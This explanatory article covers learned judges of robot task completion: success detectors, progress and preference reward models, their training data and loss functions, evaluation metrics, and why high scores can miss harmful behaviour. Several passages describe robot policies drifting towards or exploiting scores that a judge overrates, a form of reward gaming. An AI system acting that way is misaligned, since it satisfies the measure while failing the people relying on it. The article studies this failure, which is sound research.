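# Learned judges of robot task completion and how they fail

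## What learned judges of robot behaviour do

A learned judge of robot behaviour is a model trained to evaluate what a robot has done. It takes an instruction and a recording, usually camera video, and outputs a verdict on whether the robot completed the task, how far it got, or which of several tries went better. Researchers use these verdicts in place of a human observer or a hand-written test to train robots, select recordings for robots to learn from, decide when a robot should try again, and choose between possible motions before the robot moves.

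A robot arm told to open the middle drawer of a chest may pull out the upper drawer instead. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, studied this mistake in simulation, where they could measure how far each drawer moved. They counted an attempt as a success if the middle drawer came out by at least 54 millimetres. If it did not, and the upper drawer (which started partly open) came out by more than a further 20 millimetres, they recorded a wrong-object failure. This check takes only a few lines of code because a physics simulator stores the position of every drawer. Camera images don't include these positions, and the general-purpose judge that *Robometer* (2026) presents, which works from images, scored an attempt on the upper drawer as highly as one on the middle drawer.

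A robot's *policy* is the program, usually a neural network, that turns what the robot senses into actions. An *attempt*, or rollout, is one recorded execution of a task from start to finish. A *vision-language model* (VLM) takes text with images or video and answers in text. A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) takes images and an instruction and outputs robot actions, so it can serve as a policy. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced a recent VLA from Google DeepMind. VLMs and VLAs often work together. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a model that plans a task, follows its progress on live video and hands each movement to a VLA.

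### Why rules and human observers do not scale

A hand-written success check can work well for a single task. *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (Du, Konyushkova and colleagues, 2023) cites games and control problems where engineers can write one. Most real tasks are harder to check, partly because a program must infer the arrangement of objects from pixels and the goal may be ambiguous.

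In *So You Think You Can Scale Up Autonomous Robot Data Collection?*, Mirchandani, Belkhale and colleagues (2024) wanted a robot to practise folding socks and learn only from its successes. Rules about the shape and area of the cloth had worked for simpler folding tasks in earlier research, but they could not reliably detect whether the robot had folded the sock in half. One common failure was a Z-shaped double fold, which is hard to see without depth information. The researchers tried a shorter, stiffer sock and a table with more friction, but eventually changed the task to hanging an oven mitt on a hook, where a colour threshold was enough to detect success.

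A rule can encode the wrong condition even with full access to a simulator. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of simulated tasks that found a check that counted a bottle knocked off the table as placed in a bin.

Checks for open-ended instructions take more work to write, because each new instruction may need a new rule. In *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*, Hu, Shridhar and colleagues (2026) gave robots instructions such as "Put the sourest fruit in the bowl". Someone writing a check for that instruction has to decide which fruit is the sourest before measuring anything, and can't reuse the check for the next instruction.

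Human observers cope with all of this, but slowly. *AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) reports that one comprehensive evaluation of OpenVLA, an openly available VLA, took more than 2,500 attempts and more than 100 hours of human labour. That is around two and a half minutes per attempt, including the time to reset the scene and run the robot. Developers repeat such evaluations many times while they build a model. A learned judge costs far less per verdict, but *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of roughly 150 ways of checking robot policies, found that as verdicts become cheaper, earlier and more frequent, a high score tends to be less informative about the task.

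### The general form of a judge

Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, write a judge as a function:

ŷ = F(g, e)

Here g is the task specification, e is the evidence from the robot's execution, and ŷ is the output. In the drawer case, g is the sentence "open the middle drawer" and e is a few video frames. The evidence can also include joint positions or a proposed action, and g can be a picture of the goal instead of a sentence.

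Learned judges produce more kinds of output than the word "reward" suggests. A *success detector* returns yes or no. A *progress score* is an estimate, often from 0 to 1, of how far the attempt has advanced. Other judges compare two attempts and rank them. A *reward model* is any judge whose numerical score is used to train or steer a policy. A *behaviour critic* describes in words what was undesirable in an attempt.

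The verdict depends only on g, e and what the model learned in training, so the wording of the task matters. Zhou and colleagues give "Is the drawer open? Answer yes or no" as an example question for their success detector. That is precise enough in a scene with one drawer of interest, but with a whole chest of drawers in view, it would permit a "yes" when the wrong drawer is open. The camera views matter too. Graesser and Xu (2026), in *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*, note that objects hidden from view and poor lighting complicate success detection, and that many robots therefore combine an overhead camera with one on the wrist. If the gripper hides the gap between the drawer and its frame in every view, the judge has to guess whether the drawer is open.

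### Four uses, and the cost of one wrong verdict

Suppose the judge wrongly approves the attempt on the upper drawer. Li and colleagues point out that the consequences of this error depend on how the system uses the verdict. Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026), in *FailBench*, add that developers typically treat the verdict as ground truth, so later steps are unlikely to catch the error.

When the verdict is used as a *reward for training*, it changes the policy. In reinforcement learning, a robot makes many attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make actions followed by high scores more probable. One mistaken reward makes the robot slightly more likely to go for the upper drawer again, and the judge will probably make the same mistake when it does. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) finds that false rewards hurt learning much more than missed ones.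 If the judge overlooks some successes but rewards others, the policy can still learn to reach the goal, though perhaps more slowly and less well.

When used as a *filter for training data*, the verdict determines which recordings a policy will imitate. In the simplest version, which Mirchandani and colleagues call filtered behaviour cloning, a robot runs its current policy, keeps the attempts that pass the success check, and trains a new policy on them and human demonstrations. The upper-drawer recording is now in the data set, labelled "open the middle drawer". *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) explains that a false success enters the training set as a positive example, and the policy receives no sign that the behaviour ended badly. The recording remains in the data used to train later policies until someone finds it. Rejecting a good attempt wastes the robot time spent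 on it.

A verdict can also *trigger a retry or a new plan* while the robot is working. Graesser and Xu describe success detection as the way to choose between trying again and moving to the next stage of a plan. If the task is to open the middle drawer and take out a spoon, a false "done" sends the robot reaching for a spoon in a closed drawer, and a false "not done" makes it repeat a finished step. One such error may waste only seconds, but Hu and colleagues warn that a real detector's errors are likely to persist from one moment to the next, because the scene has barely changed, and the robot can then stall on a step it has already completed. Li and colleagues cite a study of failure monitors in which the harm from needless resets outweighed the benefit of even an otherwise perfect, instant detector once its false-alarm rate exceeded about 2% to 3%.

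The last use is to *rank candidate motions* before the robot executes any of them. In *best-of-N selection*, the policy proposes N motions, the judge scores each one against the instruction and the current camera view, and the robot executes the one with the highest score. *VeriSpace* (2026) and *DiVeR* (2026) both do this with a VLA proposing the candidates. If the judge ranks them wrongly, the robot makes one short bad motion, such as moving the gripper towards the wrong handle, and the system can then sample again from a new image. It loses that chance to recover if the motion breaks something or hits someone. Wan and colleagues observe that a single incorrect action can cause the task to fail or damage hardware.

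These uses place different demands on the judge's score. Liang and colleagues note that selection only requires the judge to rank the candidates correctly. If it overrates them all by the same amount, the robot still executes the best one. A retry trigger compares the score with a fixed threshold, so the same inflation could make a failed attempt count as a success. Training is the most demanding use, because the policy changes in response to the score and can drift towards whatever the judge overrates.

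### Completion and acceptable execution

Whether a robot did the task is a separate question from whether it did so in a way that people would accept. *Task Success is not Enough* (Guan, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), which compared automated critiques with human ones, gives the example of a robot that hands a person scissors with the pointed end towards them. The robot has followed the instruction as written. In another example, a robot forces open a cabinet door and may damage the hinge, although no damage is immediately visible.

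Guan and colleagues define the distinction with sets. S_g is the set of all states that satisfy the instruction, and S_g* is the subset that also satisfies common human preferences. The undesirable successes are the states in S_g but outside S_g*. A reward function that gives 1 for any state in S_g gives the same reward whether the robot offers scissors handle first or point first. If the point-first grip is quicker or easier, training on that reward favours it.

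Guan and colleagues argue that the preferences missing from an instruction cannot all be written into it, because the considerations that bear on household tasks, unlike the rules of Go, cannot be fully listed. They propose instead using a VLM as a behaviour critic that draws on its general knowledge to identify what went wrong.

A robot can also complete the drawer task in undesirable ways. It can pull the middle drawer out by the full 54 millimetres but drag the upper one open too. Luo and colleagues therefore also counted every attempt that opened the upper drawer by more than 20 millimetres, whatever happened to the middle one. A robot could also open the correct drawer quickly and hit the knee of someone standing beside it. A photograph taken afterwards would show a correctly opened drawer. To reject that attempt, a judge needs evidence from the motion itself, and perhaps a measurement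 of speed or force, which cameras measure poorly.

### Counting errors

A *false positive* is a judge's approval of an attempt that people or physical measurements would reject. A *false negative* is a rejection of an attempt they would accept. Whether a verdict is an error depends on the question it is used to answer. A success detector that returns "yes" for the point-first scissors is right that the task was completed, but the same "yes" is a false positive if a system uses it to mean that the behaviour was acceptable. Research on failure monitors often reverses these terms. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), for instance, counts a failed attempt as the "positive" case, so a false positive is a false alarm.

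Imagine 100 attempts at the drawer, of which 20 succeed and 80 fail. A judge approves 18 of the successes and 24 of the failures. It has made 2 false negatives and 24 false positives, and 74 of its 100 verdicts are correct. A judge that rejected everything would do better by that count, with 80 correct. Researchers therefore often report *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures judged correctly:

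balanced accuracy = ½ (18/20 + 56/80) = ½ (0.90 + 0.70) = 0.80

The judge that rejects everything gets ½ (0 + 1) = 0.50, the same as guessing.

A balanced accuracy of 0.80 may still be too low for filtering training data or grading policies. The judge in this example approved 42 attempts, 24 of which were failures. If it were used as a filter, more than half of the "successes" in the training set would be failures. If it were used as an automatic grader, it would report a 42% success rate for a policy that actually succeeds 20% of the time. Weaker policies make this problem worse because they produce more failures that the judge can approve by mistake.

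The usual measure for judges that return a score is *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen success scores above a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.50 and perfect separation gives 1. If two successes score 0.9 and 0.6, and three failures score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the success scores higher in five of the six success–failure pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

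Now let the failure with the score of 0.7 be the attempt on the upper drawer, while in the other two the gripper never reached a handle. Against those two, the judge separates successes perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. Against the upper-drawer attempt it manages only one pair in two, which is no better than guessing. Luo and colleagues give the general relation:

A = λ A_W + (1 − λ) A_N

A is the overall AUROC, A_W is the AUROC of successes against wrong-object failures, A_N is the AUROC of successes against all other failures, and λ is the share of failures that involve the wrong object. Here λ is 1/3, and 1/3 × 0.5 + 2/3 × 1 gives 0.83 again. When wrong-object failures are rare, λ is small and they barely affect the overall AUROC. A judge with a good overall AUROC may therefore still be unable to reject the particular failure that matters.

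### From single-task classifiers to general models

The first learned judges covered narrow sets of tasks. Researchers collected examples of success, or asked people which of two attempts was better, and used this data to train a classifier or reward model. Du and colleagues note that these models were often accurate only for the tasks and conditions in their training data. Around 2022, several groups began using CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a piece of text, to reward robots according to how well a camera image matched a description of the goal. Du and colleagues then framed success detection as a question for a VLM, "Did the robot successfully…?", and fine-tuned an existing model on human labels to answer yes or no. More recent judges learn from recordings of many tasks and several kinds of robot, including failed and partly completed attempts, and some developers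 now offer success detection as a standard ability of general robotics models. Liang and colleagues counted 114 methods in their 2026 survey, ranging from similarity scores to models that return success, progress and preference together.

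## How the judges are built and trained

Most current judges start from a model pretrained on large amounts of general image and text data. Developers then choose what the judge outputs and which examples to train it on. The examples matter especially for safety, because a judge trained only on well-executed tasks has had little chance to learn to give a low score when a robot finishes its task but hurts someone.

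### Similarity between an image and a sentence

CLIP contains two neural networks. One converts an image into a vector (a list of numbers), and the other converts a sentence into a vector of the same length. CLIP's training brought the vectors of an image and its own caption closer together and moved those of mismatched pairs apart. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used the cosine of the angle between two such vectors as a reward:

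R = (v · l) / (‖v‖ ‖l‖)

Here v is the vector of the current camera image and l is the vector of a task description, such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". The reward is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Nobody has to label any attempts, and CLIP does not change.

A picture of a humanoid robot standing up also matches "a humanoid robot kneeling" fairly well, since most of the description is true of it. To reduce this effect, Rocamonde and colleagues added a baseline description, "a humanoid robot", and drew a line through the vectors of the baseline and the goal. Projecting the image's vector onto this line removes features that have nothing to do with the difference between the two descriptions. With v and l scaled to length 1, and p as the projection of v, the reward becomes:

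R = 1 − ½ ‖αp + (1 − α)v − l‖²

The setting α controls how much of the projection to use. At α = 0 the formula reduces to the plain cosine, and at α = 1 it ignores everything off the line. Rocamonde and colleagues preferred values in between, because the line might miss something relevant. They also found that the images had to look reasonably realistic. In a simulated task where a car has to climb a hill, the reward rose smoothly towards the goal only after they added textures to the hill and the car.

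A single image can't show whether a drawer is opening or closing. *RoboCLIP* (2023) instead compares the video of a whole attempt with a sentence or a demonstration video. It gives the similarity as a reward at the end of the attempt and zero at every earlier step. Similarity rewards remain in use partly because they are fast to compute. *Reward-Zero* (2026), which adds a similarity reward to a hand-written one, reports about 5 milliseconds per frame, compared with about 2 seconds for methods in which a VLM first writes a caption.

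The weakness of all these scores is that they measure overall resemblance. A chest with its upper drawer open matches the instruction "open the middle drawer" in almost every respect, so it may score almost the same as a chest with the middle drawer open.

### Asking whether the task was done

Du and colleagues made the training data for SuccessVQA, their 2023 success detector, by having human raters watch recorded attempts and mark the frame where the task first succeeded. If raters disagreed, the majority decided whether the attempt had succeeded, and the median of their marks set the moment of success. Du and colleagues then cut each recording into clips of eight frames, one per second, and paired each clip with a yes-or-no question about the task. The correct answer was "yes" if the clip ended in a successful state. For one simulated household, this produced 1.4 million clips from about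 547,000 attempts.

They fine-tuned Flamingo, a 3-billion-parameter VLM, on these questions. Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on a narrower set of examples. They adjusted the layers that process images and left the language layers unchanged. To judge a complete attempt by a real robot, they required a "no" for the first clip and a "yes" for the last. This prevents the robot from getting credit for a task that was already complete when it started, but the clips in between don't affect the verdict.

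Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, presents a recent judge of the same general type. RoboJev receives the instruction, ten evenly spaced frames from the main camera, and the final frame from any other camera. It does not write an explanation. It computes one score for the word "true" (z₁) and one for the word "false" (z₀), and converts them into a probability of success:

p = e^((z₁ + b₁)/T) / [e^((z₀ + b₀)/T) + e^((z₁ + b₁)/T)]

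The corrections b₀ and b₁ and the temperature T make the probability *calibrated*, meaning that about 80% of attempts scored near 0.8 should be successes. Chen fitted these values on recordings not used in training, which gave T = 0.9 and corrections close to zero. When "true" outscores "false" by 2, the probability is about 0.90, compared with 0.88 without the temperature. A judge calibrated on one set of robots may not be calibrated on another, and RoboJev's calibration was worse in laboratories absent from its robot training data.

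Chen left the image-processing part of the original VLM unchanged and trained a small set of additional weights in the language part, the reverse of Du and colleagues' choice. The loss, which is the quantity that training tries to minimise, is:

L = w · CE(y, q) + λa · KL(q₀ ‖ q)

The cross-entropy term, CE, is large when the model's answer q gives a low probability to the correct label y. The weight w stops the more common label in a data source from dominating. The KL term measures how far q has moved from q₀, the answer the model gave before this training. Chen switched the KL term on (a = 1, with λ = 1) for large research data sets and off (a = 0) for the others, to limit how much general ability the model lost while specialising.

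The training data contained 52,598 recordings. More than half came from the sources collected for Robometer. Another 10,216 came from robot hobbyists and researchers who had shared them publicly, and other AI models labeled these. Chen started with recordings on which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol gave the same answer with at least 90% confidence after viewing four frames, then discarded any on which Claude Opus 5.5 had given a different answer. Chen acknowledges that this cannot remove mistakes the models share.

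RoboJev's prompt defines success as completing the instruction by the end of the attempt. A dropped object, a wrong placement, an unfinished attempt or a different task counts as failure. The definition has no category for completing the task with rough handling, which the judge could also miss because ten evenly spaced frames from a one-minute attempt are almost seven seconds apart. Chen notes that a brief contact or spill can fall between frames, and warns against treating the detector as a safety monitor.

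### Estimating progress

A progress score gives a robot credit for getting close, which a yes-or-no verdict does not. But training a judge to give progress scores requires labels for every frame, and people rarely provide them. Developers therefore tend to use time as a substitute. In a successful demonstration with T frames, they label frame t with a progress of t/T, so the frame halfway through counts as 50% complete.

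In *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024) obtained such scores from an existing VLM without training it. In their method, Generative Value Learning (GVL), they give the VLM the task description and 30 frames and prompt it for a completion percentage for each frame. When they gave it the frames in their original order, it tended to return steadily rising percentages for every video, good or bad. They suggest that training on ordered video had made the order a cue.

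One method shuffles the frames of a video so that the VLM has to estimate progress from what each frame shows. It keeps the first frame as a labelled starting point, because a video of a drawer opening can pass for one of a drawer closing when played backwards. The VLM estimates the percentage of progress for one frame at a time, with access to all the frames and its earlier answers, which helps keep the estimates consistent. Adding a few solved examples to the prompt, even of people doing other tasks, can improve the estimates.

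Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReWiND*, trained a much smaller model to estimate progress. Its loss has three parts:

L_match = Σ (R(o₁…o_t, z) − t/T)², summed over t = 1 to T

L_mismatch = Σ R(o′₁…o′_t, z)², summed over t = 1 to T

L_rewind = Σ (R(o₁…o_t, z) − t/T)², summed over t = 1 to i, plus Σ (R(o₁…o_i, o_{i−1}…o_{i−t}, z) − (i − t)/T)², summed over t = 1 to k

R is the model's progress score, z is the instruction, and o₁ to o_t are the frames so far. *L_match* trains the model to output t/T at frame t of a demonstration that fits the instruction. *L_mismatch* uses a video o′ that doesn't fit the instruction, so the correct score is zero at every frame, however smoothly the robot moves. *L_rewind* plays a demonstration forwards to a random frame i and then backwards for k frames, with targets that rise and then fall. With T = 10, i = 6 and k = 3, the targets are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3,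 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. If the robot has just gripped a cup at frame 6, the reversed frames look as if it is losing its grip.

ReWiND uses existing, fixed networks to turn the images and the instruction into vectors, and trains only a small network that combines these vectors. Zhang and colleagues marked only the first frame's position, because a network given each frame's number could predict t/T without using the image. They trained the network on about 356,000 recordings from Open X-Embodiment, a large shared collection of robot demonstrations, and on roughly five demonstrations for each of 15 to 20 tasks in the robot's own setting. A language model wrote five to ten rewordings of each instruction for those tasks.

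These techniques stop a judge from just counting frames, but the labels still equate progress with time, so the target keeps rising even while a demonstrator pauses for two seconds. Zhang and colleagues had a human supervisor decide when a task was finished during robot training instead of using the ReWiND score, because the range of scores varied too much between new tasks for a fixed threshold to work.

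### Comparing two states or two attempts

It can be easier to tell which of two images is closer to the goal than to put a percentage on either. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, trained a VLM to make comparisons of this kind. It receives the task description and images of four moments: the start, the goal, a "before" state p and an "after" state q. Several cameras can contribute images of each moment. The output is a signed number that Tan and colleagues call a hop. If Φ is progress, from 0 at the start to 1 at the goal, the hop is:

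H = (Φ(q) − Φ(p)) / (1 − Φ(p)) when q is at least as far along as p

H = (Φ(q) − Φ(p)) / Φ(p) when q is less far along than p

A move from 0.4 to 0.7 covers half of the remaining distance, so H = 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. A slip from 0.7 back to 0.4 loses three-sevenths of the robot's progress, so H = −0.3/0.7, or about −0.43. Adding up plain differences could take the total above 1 or below 0 as errors accumulate. Hops avoid this because the judge can never add more than the remaining distance or remove more than the robot has gained.

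Chained hops can still drift within those limits. Tan and colleagues therefore average three estimates of progress: one that builds on the previous frame, one that compares the current state with the start, and one that compares it with the goal. They also offer an optional safeguard for unfamiliar scenes, where the start and goal estimates tend to disagree. The more these two estimates disagree, the less the judge changes its running score. This is meant to stop a policy from exploiting falsely high scores in situations the judge wasn't trained on.

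The hop labels come from successful recordings in which people marked the boundaries between subtasks. Tan and colleagues gave each subtask the same number of sample points, so each contributes an equal share of the progress however long it took. This follows the structure of a task more closely than t/T does. The sampling produced 35 million training pairs, including pairs in reverse order and pairs with almost no change, from about 3,400 hours of robot and human video. They adapt the judge to a new task by fine-tuning it on a single human demonstration.

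Comparisons can also involve entire attempts. If someone prefers attempt A to attempt B, a judge can learn a hidden score, or utility u, for each. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which Liang and colleagues describe as a logistic function of the difference between the utilities:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u_A − u_B)))

Training adjusts the utilities so that the choices people made become more probable. If u_A = 2 and u_B = 1, the formula gives A a 73% chance of being the preferred attempt. Utilities of 12 and 11 also give 73%, because only the difference matters. No utility value therefore indicates that a task is done, and the better of two attempts may still be a failure.

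What the utility measures depends on the instructions given to the people or models comparing the attempts. Raters told to choose the attempt that opened the drawer further will produce a different judge from raters told to choose the gentler one, even if both groups watch the same recordings. In Freeform Preference Learning, a method described by Liang and colleagues, people compare attempts under a criterion written in ordinary language. Pairwise comparisons can therefore teach a judge about how a robot moves, if raters are asked to compare that.

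### Grades and combined outputs

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) combines success and partial progress in a single grade from 1 to 5. Its judges are fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-VL, an openly available VLM, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. Each judge receives the instruction and the video of a complete attempt. It returns 1 if nothing relevant to the goal has changed, 2 for a small but insufficient change, 3 for good progress that still violates major requirements, 4 if a single minor requirement is missing, and 5 if the result meets every requirement. People can apply five levels more consistently than a continuous scale. In preliminary simulations, policies also learned faster from such grades than from a learned yes-or-no reward.

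Each level of this rubric describes the final state, so a collision on the way to a perfect placement lowers the grade only if the instruction rules out collisions or the collision leaves a visible trace.

*Robometer* produces each of its three outputs with a separate small network, or head, added to one Qwen3-VL model. It trains the heads together with the loss L = L_pref + L_prog + L_succ. Each training input is an instruction and two videos of eight frames each. Because the videos are the same length, the judge can't use duration as a sign of quality.

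The *progress head* gives a score after each frame of one video, using only the frames up to that point. It divides the range from 0 to 1 into ten bins, assigns a probability to each, and returns the average. The probabilities can represent uncertainty better than a single estimate, but the average hides some of it. A score of 0.5 may mean that the task is half finished, or that the judge assigns equal probability to the task being finished and not yet started.

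At each frame, the *success head* gives the probability that the task is complete. In demonstrations, its target is 1 at the last frame and 0 before that. Some operators kept recording after they finished, so the developers inspected ten recordings from each data source to find where the task ended.

The *preference head* receives information from both videos and predicts which one carries out the instruction better. Unlike a Bradley–Terry judge, it does not calculate a separate utility for each video and subtract one from the other, so it could prefer video A to B, B to C, and C to A.

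The preference head lets the developers train on failed attempts without progress labels. Labellers would find it hard to judge how complete a failed attempt was at each frame, but they can easily tell that it was worse than a successful demonstration. The training dataset, RBM-1M, contains more than a million recordings from 21 types of robot, along with videos of people, and deliberately includes failures.

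### One score, several possible questions

Most of these designs can produce a number between 0 and 1, but its meaning differs from one design to another. Liang and colleagues sort judges into five families by what their output represents before any later processing. The table shows what a score of 0.8 means in each family for the task "open the middle drawer".

| Family | Question | Example of a judge | Possible meaning of 0.8 |
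|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Is the task done, or will it fail? | RoboJev | There is an 80% chance that the drawer is open |
| Absolute progress | How far along is the task? | ReWiND | The robot has done four-fifths of the task |
| Relative | Which state or attempt is better? | Robo-Dopamine | The latest movement covered 80% of the remaining distance |
| Temporal value | Which stage is it at, and how well is it going? | A model that predicts a policy's future reward | This policy has an 80% chance of succeeding from here |
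| Hybrid | Several of these at once | Robometer | It depends on which head produced the score |

The temporal-value entry assumes a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with later rewards counting as much as earlier ones. Other judges in that family return quantities such as the number of seconds until completion. Liang and colleagues place RoboReward in the outcome family, even though it gives credit for partial success, because it grades how a whole attempt ended.

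Suppose the robot opens the drawer and lets go, and the drawer slides shut. An accurate outcome score should fall to nearly 0, an accurate progress score should return to its starting value, and a comparison of the open and closed states should give a hop of about −1. The temporal value may remain high if the policy usually reopens the drawer, as Liang and colleagues point out for lost achievements in general. That value would correctly predict what the policy can still achieve, but a developer who used it to select successful recordings could accept one that ends with the drawer closed.

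### Where negative examples come from

Every judge that learns from robot data needs examples that deserve a low score. Most large robot datasets consist of demonstrations for policies to imitate, so they contain few failures. Lee and colleagues gave the top grade to every unaltered recording they took from Open X-Embodiment, since all of them were demonstrations. They then used these recordings to create examples of failure.

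The methods of RoboReward and Robometer can turn one video of a success into several training examples. In one of their example videos, a robot puts a pepper into a pot on a stove. Imagine that this video has ten frames, and that the robot grips the pepper in frame 4 and releases it in frame 9.

| Training example | Video | Instruction | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original success | Frames 1–10 | Put the pepper in the pot | Grade 5 |
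| Failure | Frames 1–10 | Clean the pot on the stove | Grade 1 |
| Partial success | Frames 1–6 | Put the pepper in the pot | A lower grade, such as 2 |
| Preference pair | Frames 2–8, against frames 2–8 followed by 7, 6 and 5 | Put the pepper in the pot | The forward video is better |

*Relabelled instructions* produce the failure in the table. Lee and colleagues used a VLM to describe each successful video in detail, and language models to propose other instructions that the video would satisfy only partly or not at all. For example, "Place pepper in the shelf" earns partial credit because the robot did move the pepper. An automatic check then removed examples whose grade did not fit the rubric. Since the video is the same each time, the judge can learn the correct grades only by using the instruction. How precisely it learns to do so depends on how similar the instructions are, because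 a judge can reject "clean the pot" without working out exactly where the pepper landed.

Clipped videos serve as examples of partial success and train a judge to distinguish unfinished attempts from finished ones. Chen also uses them as failures, but gives them a fixed weight of 0.5, the same as examples with mismatched instructions. Chen warns that a clipped video may still fulfil a simpler instruction. Clipping cannot produce examples in which the robot completes every movement but gets the wrong result.

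*Reversed videos* serve as the worse half of the preference pair. They teach a judge that a robot can undo its progress, which ordinary demonstrations never show. Liang and colleagues object that real setbacks happen forwards in time. A pepper that slips out of a gripper falls and may roll away, whereas the reversed video shows the arm carrying it smoothly back to where it started. Zhang and colleagues accept that some reversed sequences are physically impossible, but argue that this does no harm because the judge will never encounter them in use. Their argument resolves the concern about impossible sequences, but it does not show that a judge trained on them will recognise a real fall.

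*Simulated errors* come closer to physical failure. A developer can disturb a robot's movements in a simulator, which can record exactly what went wrong. AHA and Guardian, two judges in Liang and colleagues' survey, learned from simulated failures both to detect errors and to explain their causes. But a judge trained this way learns only from failures the developer thought to create, and it may learn to recognise quirks of the simulator instead of the failures themselves.

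*Real failures* contain mistakes that nobody designed. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) argue in *Position* that altered demonstrations cannot faithfully represent the failures that dominate when a policy controls the robot, where each action affects what the robot faces next. Lee and colleagues took natural successes and failures from RoboArena, a project in which people at different institutions test robot policies. Human evaluators had scored these attempts from 0 to 100. The RoboMIND data set includes about 5,000 failures that occurred while people were controlling robots remotely, with notes on their causes.

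To test the effect of the artificial negatives, Lee and colleagues trained their smaller model without them. Its average error on their benchmark rose from 0.845 to 1.450 grade points. Leaving out only the clipped videos raised it to 1.075. On the RoboArena portion of the benchmark, where the failures were real, removing all the artificial negatives had almost no effect on the average error, which was 0.797 without them and 0.806 with them.

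They conclude that artificial negatives provide a breadth that RoboArena cannot, because it has only one type of robot. This is plausible, but the rest of the benchmark also contains negatives made by the same process, although people checked the labels. The large improvement therefore mainly shows that the model learned to recognise artificial failures on many robots. It is weaker evidence that the model would recognise the failures those robots actually produce.

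### Why successful demonstrations teach little about harm

Tian and colleagues explain why robot datasets contain so little bad behaviour. Toxic or illogical text for training a language model's judge is plentiful and easy to generate, but each robot failure takes real time to produce and may damage equipment. Dangerous behaviour is the kind people least want to collect on purpose. When failures do happen, researchers often remove them so that policies trained by imitation don't copy them. Companies and laboratories may also keep them private.

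Creating negative examples from successful recordings does not fill this gap. Suppose that in frame 3 of the pepper video the arm knocks a bystander's wrist, and the robot then completes the task. The original recording still gets a grade of 5. Under time-based labels, the target progress is 0.3 at contact and 0.4 one frame later, the same as if the arm had passed at a safe distance.

The artificial negatives contain the same blow, but one gets a low label because nobody cleaned the pot, and another because the video stops early. In the preference pair, both videos include the blow, and one ranks lower because the robot appears to undo its work. Since the blow occurs with both high and low labels, training gives a judge no basis for associating it with either, and more examples of this kind would not change that.

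Training on real failures helps only if their labels reflect the harm. RoboJev's labels record only whether the robot completed the instruction. RoboArena's evaluators choose between attempts and give written reasons, and Tian and colleagues report that these reasons can include unsafe contact. But RoboReward's training uses the numerical scores, which reflect a collision only if the evaluator deducted points for it.

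Tian and colleagues call on researchers to release recordings of failed, clumsy and hazardous behaviour, and to develop better ways of simulating it. They found that adding even a few videos of real failures to a VLM's prompt brought its judgments closer to those of people. To help a judge penalise hitting a bystander's wrist, the most useful example would be a pair of attempts that both put the pepper in the pot, with the one that hits the person labelled as worse. Since no one would deliberately injure a bystander to record this, the footage would have to come from an accident, a simulation or a staged collision with a dummy.

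## Why a high score need not mean acceptable behaviour

Even a judge trained on examples of harm gives trustworthy scores only if the question it is asked covers the harm, the recording shows the harm, and the scores stay reliable once a robot starts choosing its behaviour to raise them.

### What the instruction leaves out

The goal-only reward that Guan and colleagues describe cannot separate acceptable completions (S_g*) from the rest of S_g, however accurately a judge detects that the goal was reached. It can also give quicker but undesirable completions a substantial advantage, because reinforcement learning usually multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, for every step the robot takes to reach it. With γ = 0.95, a careful approach that takes three more steps than a rough one receives about 14% less reward.

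This matters in practice only if robots often complete tasks in ways people would reject. In *SafeManip*, Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026) ran seven policies on 50 kitchen tasks and 40 tabletop tasks in simulation, and checked every attempt against rules about contact, grasping, spills, food hygiene and similar matters. On the kitchen tasks, each policy broke at least one rule in between 29% and 42% of its attempts, and some of those attempts completed the task. Most of the rules protect objects and food, so these figures are not injury rates.

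Success was still some evidence of safety. Huang and colleagues counted violations per opportunity, where an opportunity is an event, such as a grasp or a release, that makes a rule apply. Failed attempts had between 1.7 and 7 times the violation rate of successful ones. Serving food onto plates was an exception: successful attempts had about 0.10 violations per opportunity, compared with 0.06 across all attempts.

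More capable policies were also safer on the tabletop tasks. In the kitchens they tended to be less safe, but with only five policies the correlation was not statistically significant. A comparison of three ways of training the same model is more informative. The best had roughly three times the success rate of the worst, but all three had about 0.05 violations per opportunity, so the model completed more tasks without making each grasp, release or contact safer overall.

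### What the camera does not record

Asking the judge a better question can make up for an incomplete instruction, but not for missing evidence. If two attempts at the same task produce the same video, a judge that sees only the video cannot tell them apart. *Visuo-Tactile World Models* (2026) gives the example of a robot hand around a cup. From a distance, the hand may look the same whether it is not touching the cup, touching it lightly or gripping it firmly.

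Suppose 100 handovers look identical on video, but in five of them the gripper painfully squeezes the person's fingers. A judge that sees only the video can do no better than give each handover a 95% chance of being acceptable. That score is perfectly calibrated, but a system that approves anything above 90% will approve all five painful handovers.

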